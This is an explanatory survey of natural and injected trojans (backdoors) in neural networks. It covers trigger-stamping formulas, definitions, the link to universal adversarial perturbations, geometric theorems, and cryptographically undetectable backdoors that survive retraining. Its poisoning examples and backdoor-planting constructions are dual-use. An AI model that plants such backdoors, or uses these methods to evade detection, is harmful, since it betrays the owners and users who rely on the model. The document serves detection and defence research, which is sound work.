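# Natural and injected trojans in neural networks: how they form, how they differ and how they are removed

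## What natural and injected trojans are

A neural network has a trojan if one fixed change to almost any input makes it give one particular wrong output, called the target label. The change, called the trigger, may be a small patch on a photograph, an extra word in a sentence or a colour filter over a whole picture. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects. Security researchers first studied injected trojans, which an attacker creates by tampering with the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. They later found natural trojans, which have the same effect but occur in networks that nobody has tampered with. Many papers use "backdoor" for either kind.

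*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares an injected trojan with a natural one. Both are in networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. An attacker injected the first by pasting a fixed patch on some of the training photographs and labelling them with the target class. The patch covers about 48 × 48 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 4.6% of it. To find a natural trojan, Tao, Wang and colleagues downloaded VGG16, a widely used image network already trained on clean data, from the official site of the PyTorch software library. They then searched for a patch that would also make the network predict a target label. They found one of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, that causes the network to give 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images the same label.

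The natural patch has about a fifth of the area of the planted one, and using it requires only the trained network and a few sample inputs, with no access to the training. This shows that an attacker can sometimes skip the poisoning, though one pair of patches from two different networks cannot show that natural triggers are smaller in general. Text models have the same weakness. Tao and colleagues took a clean model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and flipped its verdict on 90% of test reviews with the single word "tomatoes". The makers of a detector called ABS had already reported a natural trojan in 2019, as Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Training with More Confidence*.

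### Stamping a trigger on an input

Both image patches follow one formula. Treat an image as a list of pixel values x. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask m has an entry between 0 and 1 for every pixel and fixes where the trigger goes and how strongly it covers what was there. The pattern t holds the trigger's own pixel values. Where m is 0 the old pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern's pixel replaces it. For an image of four pixels and a trigger that turns the last pixel white, the calculation runs as follows.

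| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1 − m) ⊙ x | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| m ⊙ t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stamped image x′ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

A second image (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 1). The two stamped images still differ in the first three pixels but now have the same fourth pixel.

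Fractional masks give fainter triggers. Some attacks blend a cartoon or a noise pattern into the whole picture with m no higher than 0.2. With m = 0.2 everywhere and the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), the first image becomes (0.36, 0.72, 0.60, 0.56), so every pixel changes by less than 0.2.

The formula with a constant m and t does not cover every trojan. A colour filter, for example, does not paste a patch. In a "dynamic" attack, a fixed function computes the patch's position and colours from each picture, so they vary between pictures. Tao and colleagues found a natural dynamic trojan in a clean DenseNet-161 network, where patches covering 6% of the image made the network classify every cat as a bird. A trojan's rule for altering inputs, which they write as a function g, stays fixed, but the pixels it changes may vary.

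### Decision regions, margins and feature space

A classifier assigns each input one label from a list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs match the labels of the training data. ReLU, max(0, z), is one of the most common activation functions. It turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph has two straight pieces that meet at zero.

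A single ReLU neuron can implement a trojan. In a toy example, the neuron computes max(0, x₄ − 0.9), where x₄ is the value of the fourth pixel, and the network adds 100 times the result to its score for "speed limit". On pictures of stop signs, the rest of the network gives "stop" a constant lead of 5 points. For the first image above, x₄ is 0.7, so the neuron outputs 0 and the answer is "stop". Stamping the image raises x₄ to 1, so the neuron outputs 0.1 and "speed limit" gains 10 points. This changes the answer to "speed limit", regardless of how the neuron's weights were set.

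Wang and colleagues define a decision region as a set of inputs to which the network gives the same label. Among stop-sign pictures in the toy case, the "speed limit" region contains those with x₄ above 0.95, and the decision boundary is at 0.95. An input's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary, which is 0.25 for the unstamped image. The trojan region is the part of the target label's region occupied by inputs carrying the trigger, which in the toy case is the slice where x₄ equals 1.

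Distance can also be measured inside the network. The outputs of any chosen layer form a list of numbers, which is a point in what researchers call feature space. This is useful because pixel distance can be misleading. For example, a colour filter changes nearly every pixel by a large amount but preserves the picture's content, so Tao and colleagues measure the size of such triggers by the change in features.

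### Two rates

Nearly every experiment on trojans reports an attack success rate and a clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns the target label, such as the 93.82% for VGG16. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. Neither number is very informative alone. For example, a broken network that labels every input "speed limit" has a 100% attack success rate for any trigger with that target label. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a successful attack as one that raises the attack success rate while preserving performance on clean data.

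The success rate also depends on which inputs it is measured on. A universal trojan works on inputs of every class. A label-specific trojan either works on only one class, as in the example of cats classified as birds, or has a target that depends on the input's class. Its trigger may work on every input of the victim class and have no effect on other classes.

### A definition that leaves out origin

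Tao and colleagues turn these ideas into four conditions intended to apply to both injected and natural trojans. In the formulas, f is the network, g is the trigger, L is a loss that is small when the network's output matches the label in question, and E is an average over inputs.

1. The network works. Its average error on ordinary inputs is small: E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η, with y the correct label.
2. The trigger is exploitable. An input that carries it receives the target label y*.
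3. One trigger serves for most inputs. Together with the second condition, this becomes E[L(f(g(x)), y*)] ≤ τ, where the average runs over the victim class, or over all classes for a universal trojan.
4. Human judgement stays the same. A person would give the altered input the label that she gave the original: E[L(h(g(x)), h(x))] ≤ γ, with h standing for the person.

The fourth condition permits visible triggers. For example, a yellow sticker on a stop sign is easy to notice but doesn't change what the sign is.

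Nobody can compute h, so in practice they replace it with a limit on distance. The trigger may move an input no further than a small bound β in some chosen space. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels, and for a filter it is the change in the image's style. The definition doesn't fix the space or the values of the bounds η, τ and β, so whether a given network contains a trojan depends partly on what the investigator chooses. When Tao and colleagues measured distance in the frequencies that make up an image, which none of the 20 injected attacks in their catalogue had used, they found natural triggers in 20 clean networks with an average attack success rate of 89.40%.

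The four conditions refer only to a finished network, a trigger and a population of inputs, not to the training data, an attacker or anyone's purpose. If two networks have identical weights, both satisfy the conditions or neither does, even if only one got its weights from poisoned data. The usual definition of a trojan also includes the network's history. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, for example, an adversary selects the target label and then produces weights that serve it. Tao and colleagues use history only to distinguish injected trojans from natural ones. An injected trojan requires malicious tampering with the data or the training procedure, while a natural one exists in a network where both were sound. Measurements are needed to determine whether the two kinds also differ in size, shape or the traces they leave inside the network.

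### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Natural trojans are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a trained network misclassifies them. An ordinary adversarial alteration is made for a single input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, note that attacking another image means solving a new optimisation problem with full knowledge of the network. Such an alteration fails the third condition, because a trigger, once found, works on inputs its finder has never seen. A trigger may also be plainly visible, and Tao and colleagues argue that for this reason training a network to withstand tiny perturbations does little to rid it of trojans.

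Universal adversarial perturbations are much harder to separate from trojans. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one small vector v that changes the network's answer when added to almost any image. They went through images one at a time. Whenever the current v failed to change the answer, they added to v the smallest vector that took that image across a decision boundary, then shrank v back to the permitted size. On VGG-16, a perturbation that altered no pixel value by more than 10 (the largest value in an image averages about 250) changed the label of 78.3% of validation images. A perturbation limited in overall length instead of per pixel changed the label of 90.3%.

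Tao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the categories apart. A universal perturbation has no target label, and it is a small bounded addition to the pixels, which cannot represent a patch that completely overwrites a few pixels or a filter that recolours the picture. The second reason is sound, but it concerns the form of the trigger more than the weakness behind it. The first is less solid. For the GoogLeNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most pointed to the same label. The algorithm did not aim for these "dominant labels", and the researchers guess that they occupy large regions of image space. For the classes in one cluster, an untargeted perturbation already acts much like a trigger with a target.

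In *Securing Code Understanding*, a study of language models for program code, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish natural triggers from universal perturbations by their cause. In their account, a natural trigger is a feature of the training data that the model learned as a shortcut, such as a variable name that happened to accompany one label. Users may then set it off by accident when they write code that contains the name. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is an artificial product of optimisation. Yet Chen and colleagues find their triggers by trigger inversion, which is itself an optimisation that searches for the input change that most reliably pushes clean inputs to a chosen label. They reply that the search only uncovers what the model had already learned. One can check this for a variable name by counting how often it occurs with each label. The check is far harder for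 a patch of 22 × 22 optimised pixels, and the four conditions do not require it, so a patch-shaped universal perturbation with a target label counts as a natural trojan under those conditions.

The overlap caused practical problems in the TrojAI programme. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced the programme in 2019 to develop methods for detecting trojans in trained networks, and extended it in 2022 to removing them. Evaluators from government and university laboratories built 19,264 networks, roughly half with planted trojans, and scored competing teams' detectors on networks the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that a detector that finds a patch causing strong misclassification may have found either a trojan or an adversarial example. The evaluators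 trained their networks to resist adversarial examples to widen the difference between the two, but false alarms remained a major issue.

### The dispute over the name

The term "trojan" comes from malicious software. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces this origin and uses the word for something an adversary injects. In that sense, "natural trojan" is close to a contradiction. The TrojAI evaluators object to the term for the same reason. Their chapter on clean image networks uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, and the presence of a brittle spot or a misleading feature does not show that any adversary has used it. However, their report still uses "natural trojans" in its summary, several headings and the chapter on large language models.

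Chen and colleagues keep the term "natural backdoor" to stress the likeness to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which programmers create unintentionally and attackers exploit. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the 2024 conference version of the VGG16 study by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, uses the term "inherent backdoor" and leaves the four conditions unchanged.

The evaluators' term is also broader. In one part of their chapter, they call a feature a natural vulnerability if altering it changes the predicted label but not the true class, whatever the new label is. Their example is a network that has learned to associate football pitches with schoolyards, so building a pitch on a military base could keep the network from recognizing the base. Under the four conditions, this would count as a trojan only if adding a pitch made the network give most bases the same wrong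 label.

How a detector is scored depends on the definition of a trojan. If a trojan requires an attacker, as in TrojAI's scoring, a detector that flags the clean VGG16 because of its 22 × 22 patch has raised a false alarm. Under the four conditions, it has made a correct detection.

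## Theory: the shape of a trojan region and the limits on telling the two kinds apart

Stamping a patch sets the same pixels to the same values in every picture, so all stamped pictures lie in one flat slice of the space of possible images. Building on this fact, Wang, Ding and colleagues argue in *Training with More Confidence* (2022) that a network with a perfect patch trojan, injected or natural, gives the target label to a whole slice, and that it can do so because parts of the network behave linearly.

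### The hyperplane theorem

The theorem concerns an ideal trojan with target label l. Write T(x, m, t) for the image x after stamping with mask m and pattern t. The trojan is *complete* if the network labels T(x, m, t) as l for every input x, which means a 100% attack success rate over all possible inputs, including random noise. The trojan is *precise* if no other trigger works, meaning that if the network does not already label x as l, it does not label T(x, m′, t′) as l for any (m′, t′) different from (m, t).

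According to the theorem, a trojan is complete and precise if and only if the set of inputs {x : Ax = b} is the network's only trojan region. Here A is the diagonal matrix with the entries of m on its diagonal, and b = At. Multiplying an image by A keeps the pixels under the mask and sets the others to 0, so Ax = b holds exactly when the pixels under the mask match the pattern. For a trigger that turns the last of four pixels white, the equation reduces to x₄ = 1.

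The proof has four steps.

1. Every stamped image satisfies the equation. Applying A to a stamped image gives A(E − A)x + AAt, where E is the identity matrix. The entries of the mask are 0 or 1, so AA = A and A(E − A) = 0. Only At is left, which is b.
2. Every solution of the equation is a stamped image. Given a solution, take any image that agrees with it outside the mask. Stamping that image produces the solution.
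3. Suppose the trojan is complete and precise. Completeness gives l to every stamped image and therefore, by steps 1 and 2, to the whole set. Any other set of this form belongs to another trigger, which precision rules out.
4. Suppose instead that the set is the only trojan region. All its points have the label l, so the trojan is complete. No other trigger has such a set, so the trojan is precise.

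Step 4 takes "the only one" in a strong sense. If another trigger's set is not a trojan region, that trigger fails on at least one input, but precision requires it to fail on every input that doesn't already have the label l. The appendix's informal summary after the proof mistakenly swaps the two conditions, which may confuse readers. It assigns the 100% success rate to precision and uniqueness to completeness, while the formal definitions and the proof use the terms as above.

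### Objections to the theorem

The word "hyperplane" fits only the smallest triggers. In a space of d dimensions, a hyperplane is the set of solutions to one equation and has d − 1 dimensions. A mask over k numbers imposes k equations and leaves a flat subspace of d − k dimensions, which has codimension k. The single-pixel trigger that Wang and colleagues use on greyscale pictures of handwritten digits gives a hyperplane. The natural patch of 22 × 22 pixels in VGG16 covers 1,452 of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, so its slice has codimension 1,452.

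Step 1 also requires a mask of zeros and ones. With m = 0.2 everywhere, as in a blended trigger, the stamped image is 0.8x + 0.2t. Wang and colleagues allow any list of real numbers as an input, and every such list equals 0.8x + 0.2t for some x. A complete blended trojan would therefore make the network assign the target label to every input. The theorem covers patches with hard edges but is not useful for blends or colour filters.

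More seriously, no trojan can meet both conditions as written unless the network gives every input the target label. Suppose a patch works on every input. Then the same patch with one more pixel added beside it also works on every input, because an image with the larger trigger still contains the smaller one. This violates the precision condition, because the larger trigger counts as a different trigger. Comparing only triggers with the same mask would remove the contradiction.

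Even after that repair, a neural network with continuous outputs could not be perfectly precise. If the target label leads by 3 points on a stamped image, a small enough change in the patch's colour won't remove that lead. Slightly different patterns therefore also work, so the region around the slice has some thickness.

The part of the argument that holds up largely restates the stamping formula in another notation. Steps 1 and 2 do not involve the network, and steps 3 and 4 replace one description of a set of inputs with another. The argument would work equally well for a lookup table. It applies to both injected and natural trojans only because it uses nothing about how either forms, and it gives no reason to expect training to produce a trojan region.

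### The relaxed version

Wang and colleagues accept that real trojans fall short of the ideal. In their relaxed version, some trigger close to the intended one succeeds on more than a threshold share of inputs, for example 90%, while the intended trigger succeeds on fewer than 100%. If T is the ideal region and T′ the real one, they write |T′ ∩ T| / |T| = α, where α is the attack success rate. This equation holds only if the size of a region means the share of stamped photographs in it, because experimenters compute α on stamped photographs. These occupy a tiny part of the slice, and most of the rest is stamped noise.

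To see what a real region looks like, they trained small networks on points in a plane that formed five round clusters, one for each class. Each network had five layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The trigger, (−, 0.6), left a point's first coordinate unchanged and set its second to 0.6, and the target was class 3. The ideal trojan region was therefore a horizontal line at height 0.6. With few poisoned examples, the networks gave the target label to only part of the line. As the share of poisoned examples grew, the attack succeeded more often and the region looked more like the ideal one. Other heights close to 0.6 also worked as triggers.

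The pictures fit the relaxed theory, but the test was easy to pass. The trigger fixed one of the two coordinates, which is the case where the slice really is a hyperplane. The poisoned examples also lay on the line, so any network that learned them had to give the target label to much of that line. None of the networks in this experiment had a natural trojan.

### How ReLU units produce a slab

Unlike the theorem, the ReLU argument includes a mechanism. A layer computes σ(Wx + b), where W is the weights, b the constants and σ the activation function. If all the sums Wx + b are positive, a ReLU layer acts as a linear function. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger makes these sums positive for many neurons at once, and they support this with activations measured in networks with planted trojans. The network's output then depends linearly on its input, so the inputs that lead to the target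 label can form a flat or nearly flat region.

In this account, natural trojans form by the same mechanism but have a different cause. A clean dataset may contain a strong pattern associated with one label, and a network can learn that pattern just as it learns a planted patch. Chance also matters in this account, because many arrangements of decision regions give about the same accuracy, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. As a result, only some runs end with a linear region, and so with a trojan.

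A variant of the toy stop-sign neuron shows what kind of region results. The neuron computes h = max(0, 10(z − 0.9)), where z is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network adds 20h to the target label's score, which is otherwise 5 points below a rival label's.

| Brightness z | Neuron output h | Points added to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | Rival wins by 5 |
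| 0.91 | 0.1 | 2 | Rival wins by 3 |
| 0.925 | 0.25 | 5 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | Target wins by 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | Target wins by 15 |

The network predicts the target class whenever z is above 0.925, whatever the values of the other pixels. This region is a slab 0.075 thick, and the ideal plane z = 1 is only its outer face.

In a real network, the rival's lead varies from picture to picture. If it is 12 points, the boundary moves to z = 0.96. If it is more than 20 points, the attack fails on that picture even with a white pixel. The inner face of the slab is therefore uneven, and the attack success rate drops below 100%.

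Larger triggers have more substitutes. Suppose the neuron computes the average brightness of four pixels instead of using just one. Four white pixels activate it, and so do three white pixels and one grey pixel at 0.75, which average 0.9375. The training data also may not determine how thick the slab is. If z stays below 0.85 in all clean examples and equals 1 in all poisoned ones, any boundary between those values fits the data equally well.

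The example also shows that the argument from linearity is incomplete. Linear scores produce flat boundaries, but a region with flat boundaries is normally thick. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear around every input, including ordinary photographs. A single effect that carries over to inputs of every class would set a trojan apart, but linearity alone doesn't guarantee such an effect.

Trojans also work in networks whose activation functions have curved parts. Wang and colleagues planted trojans in five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate was 100% with ReLU and LeakyReLU, which are made of straight pieces, and 99.93%, 99.76% and 100% with ELU, Tanhshrink and Softplus, which have curved parts. Wang and colleagues suspect that trained networks use the curved functions mostly where they are nearly straight, but the success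 rates are equally consistent with linearity mattering little.

### Shared directions in clean networks

One change seems to work on so many inputs in a clean network probably because the decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal adversarial perturbation of length 2,000 with random vectors of the same length. On a network called CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed the label of 85% of validation images, while the random vectors changed 10%. If the boundaries had faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have had to be about as long as effective random noise, which is roughly 20,000.

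They then measured the orientation of the decision boundaries. For each image, they computed the smallest change that alters the label, which is a vector perpendicular to the nearest boundary. They combined these vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, which indicate how many independent directions are needed to describe most of the vectors. The values fell quickly, so most of the vectors lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than image space. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the 100 directions with the largest singular values changed the label of nearly 38% of images that were not used in the calculation.

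Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned these observations into two theorems. One assumes that boundaries are flat near each image. Scale distances so that every image is 1 unit from its nearest boundary, and suppose the perpendicular vectors lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v, no longer than

√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

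such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is about 2.718, and ξ is a bound on how far the perpendicular vectors stick out of the subspace. With m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 33 units. Random noise needs a length of the order of √d, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

"Adding or subtracting" is a restriction because, when one flat boundary separates two classes, a step that carries one class across it pushes the other deeper into its own region. The subspace in deep networks also tends to have more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that flat boundaries explain only part of the weakness.

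Their other theorem allows boundaries to curve. If a boundary bends around an image along some direction, the image's region is narrow in that direction, and a step either way leaves it. Suppose the boundaries near most images bend like this, with curvature at least κ, along most directions in one shared subspace of m dimensions. Then a single perturbation of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, up to a factor that depends on δ, changes the label of most images. Sharper curvature means a shorter perturbation. A random vector from the subspace should work, with either sign.

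They tested this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. From 100 training images they computed the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the span of those directions changed the network's label for nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 images. The boundaries were almost flat along directions drawn at random from the whole image space.

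The theorem also accounts for two puzzling results from 2016. The first is that universal perturbations transfer between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five others. The 2017 analysis found that two different networks shared part of their subspace of curved directions. The second result is that retraining helped little. After VGG-F was trained further on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a new one still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. If the subspace has many usable directions, others would remain after the network learned to resist ten.

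### Linearity against curvature

Wang and colleagues and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe different regions. Wang and colleagues, who blame high linearity, describe the target label's region, which extends a long way in every direction that the patch does not change. The curvature theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describes the region that an unaltered image starts from, which is narrow along the perturbation. One network can have both features, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as contrary to explanations based on high linearity.

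The two accounts suggest different outcomes for training methods that make boundaries more curved, such as DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the updates. When Wang and colleagues used DP-SGD on their two-dimensional data, the target region became much more irregular and the planted trojan stopped working, though the network also misclassified many ordinary points. They attribute the effect to curvature breaking up the flat region. Under the curvature theorem, the extra bends would instead create more universal perturbations if they were in directions shared across images. Neither group tested the other's kind of trigger, so it is unclear which effect would dominate for natural patches.

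The geometry only partly explains natural trojans. The theorems cover vectors added to the input, not patches that overwrite pixels. They also show that labels change but not that they change to the same label, though the "dominant labels" in the GoogLeNet experiment suggest that they often do.

Work on features offers a possible reason. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that a network's output scores for perturbed images correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and only weakly with its scores for the clean images. The network responded more to the faint added pattern than to the photograph. The survey also reports that Jetley and colleagues found that the directions in image space that networks rely on for accuracy are the same ones that make them vulnerable. On this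 view, a natural trojan would be an exaggerated form of a useful feature, and removing it could reduce accuracy.

### Planted features that look natural

If a natural trigger is a feature the network has learned, a planted trigger may be one too. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that natural and planted triggers can't be told apart in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Defenders often borrow from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. But the guarantees in that field depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

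They support the claim with examples rather than a formal impossibility theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats on some of ImageNet's cat photographs. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to answer "cat". Two other examples needed no attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes "deer" more likely.

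Suppose two datasets are identical file for file, but an attacker pasted hats onto the cats in one, while the photographers of the other happened to photograph many cats wearing hats. A method that examines only the data, or a network trained on them, must return the same verdict for both. This argument is conclusive for identical datasets, but many real attacks are far from that case. For example, a coloured square that appears only on mislabelled pictures stands out. The argument therefore doesn't rule out methods that work on common attacks, provided they state their assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and describe a way each can fail.

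| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a certain shape or a small size | A trigger can break these limits and still be hard to spot, as the hat does |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
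| Features with many examples are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy on real data also depends on rare features |

Their own assumption is that the planted trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training data. A feature is a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average margin by which the network scores an example's label above the other labels, measured on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. If p training examples carry the trigger, the assumption is that, when k is some fixed fraction of p, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least δ.

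The reasoning behind it is that a network trained without poisoned examples does not respond to a successful trigger, while one trained with all p of them does, so g must rise steeply somewhere. This doesn't show that the rise occurs at the chosen fraction, or that no natural feature rises faster. On the second point, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a stronger natural feature would be a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

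To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts each output from the training examples present. They prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem if the formula is accurate enough for the size of δ. Exact solutions are impractical to compute, so they approximate them. The guarantee also requires a tiny δ if "every other feature" includes any set of p examples, because replacing one poisoned example with a clean one gives a feature of almost the same strength. They suggest limiting the comparison to a class of valid features.

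The assumption held in seven of their eight attack settings, where ranking examples by estimated strength placed poisoned ones above clean ones with a score of at least 97 out of 100 (a random ranking would score 50). The eighth setting scored 60.9. The attacker there had poisoned 5% of the data, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned examples. The network had already learned the trigger from these, and adding another poisoned example had no effect. With random subsets of 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.34.

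This approach measures how strongly a feature acts instead of who put it there. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method cannot tell that nobody planted it. The method also leaves out many natural trojans. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a network trained without poisoned examples does badly on inputs with the trigger, because otherwise they would consider it already compromised. An optimised patch that works on a clean network violates this assumption. There may also be no training pictures that contain the patch, and so no examples for the method to flag.

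### Undetectable trojans

The identical datasets leave no difference to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even when two networks do differ, finding the difference can take an infeasible amount of computation. In its example, a bank pays a contractor to train a network for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the network approves it.

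The definition of undetectability compares two training procedures. One returns a clean network, and the other returns a network with a trojan and a key that lets its holder change the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell which procedure produced a given network. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm may be limited to submitting inputs and reading the answers (black-box access) or may see all the weights (white-box access).

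| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks | Those from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features |
| What the examiner sees | Answers to chosen inputs | All weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for ReLU networks, a problem called sparse PCA |
| Can outsiders reuse an altered input? | No | Yes |

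A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, though no one has proved that they exist. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and are the basis for codes intended to withstand quantum computers. All the results depend on unproven assumptions that such problems are hard, so a method that reliably detected these trojans would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

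The black-box result also limits trigger inversion. Even an examiner with the full description of the backdoored network cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, so a search for triggers might turn up natural ones, which both networks would have, but not the planted one. Inspecting the weights may still reveal that a mechanism was added, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from white-box inspection.

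In the white-box result, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data and code is not enough to rule out a trojan. Adding the key, a single fixed vector, to any input flips the network's answer. In a network with two labels, the trojan's target therefore depends on the input's original class. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version.

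Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish such trojans from naturally occurring adversarial examples. Exploiting a planted trojan requires the key, whereas anyone may find and exploit a natural weakness. A trainer can plant a trojan even where honest training would leave no adversarial examples. The alteration that triggers it can also be much smaller, with a length of about d^ε for any small positive ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 150,528 and ε = 0.25, these lengths are about 20 and 388, ignoring constant factors. However, an examiner without the key cannot efficiently use these differences to identify a network with a planted trojan.

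No efficient measurement of a network's internals can therefore separate planted from clean networks in every case, because any such measurement would give practically the same distribution of results on clean networks and on those with the white-box trojans. Trojans planted by ordinary data poisoning may well be different. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that these would usually be detectable, because existing methods find statistical traces of them in feature space.

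The white-box proof also does not cover most current networks. It applies where the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output layer, but practitioners usually train every layer by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box trojan can survive such training. They also leave open whether a trojan can be both undetectable to an examiner who has the weights and useless to outsiders who see it used.

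Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, extended the black-box idea to image classifiers. Their trigger is a coded message hidden in the least significant bits of chosen pixels. A separate program checks the message and, if it is valid, replaces the network's answer. Since the classifier's weights do not change, they contain no trace of the trojan, and accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. But anyone who can inspect the whole system can see the program, so the trojan stays secret only under black-box access. Ngo and colleagues also use the mechanism defensively, to prove ownership of a network, admit authorised users and trace leaked copies.

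It may be possible to remove a trojan without being able to detect it, but further training may not work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss function. A trainer could deliver a trojaned network in this form, and the owner's retraining would leave the trojan intact.

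They also describe a defence that skips detection. The owner averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, inputs with and without the trigger get nearly the same average, whether the trojan is injected or natural. More noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a larger change.

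## Training experiments on how trojans form

In an invented example, a photo collection has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. A certain mottled texture appears in 4% of the frog pictures (200) and 0.04% of the pictures in every other class (2 per class). The texture is therefore 100 times as common among frogs as among trucks, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Because all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives odds of "frog" against "truck" that rise from 1:1 to 100:1 when the texture is present. On a logarithmic scale, where pieces of evidence add up, the texture adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of "frog" against "truck".

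Suppose an attacker takes 250 pictures from the other classes, stamps each with a white square that never occurs in the clean data, and labels them "frog". The square is in 250 of the 5,250 pictures with that label and in none of the other 44,750, so the ratio is infinite. Statisticians often avoid infinities by adding 0.5 to each count, which here gives a ratio of about 4,270.

| | Natural texture | Planted square |
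|---|---|---|
| Share of "frog" pictures that have it | 4% | 4.8% |
| Share of other pictures that have it | 0.04% | 0.001% after the correction |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | about 4,270 |
| Added to the log-odds of "frog" | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Truck picture where "truck" leads by 3 | Becomes "frog" | Becomes "frog" |
| Truck picture where "truck" leads by 6 | Stays "truck" | Becomes "frog" |

The same learning rule produces both a weak natural trojan and a strong injected one. This fits the view of Khaddaj and colleagues that a planted trigger is simply a strong feature of the training data. It also suggests how trigger inversion could find a natural trigger that no training picture contains. A search can put three independent textures into one patch. Even if each has a ratio of only 10, together they add 6.9, which is enough to change the classification of the harder truck picture.

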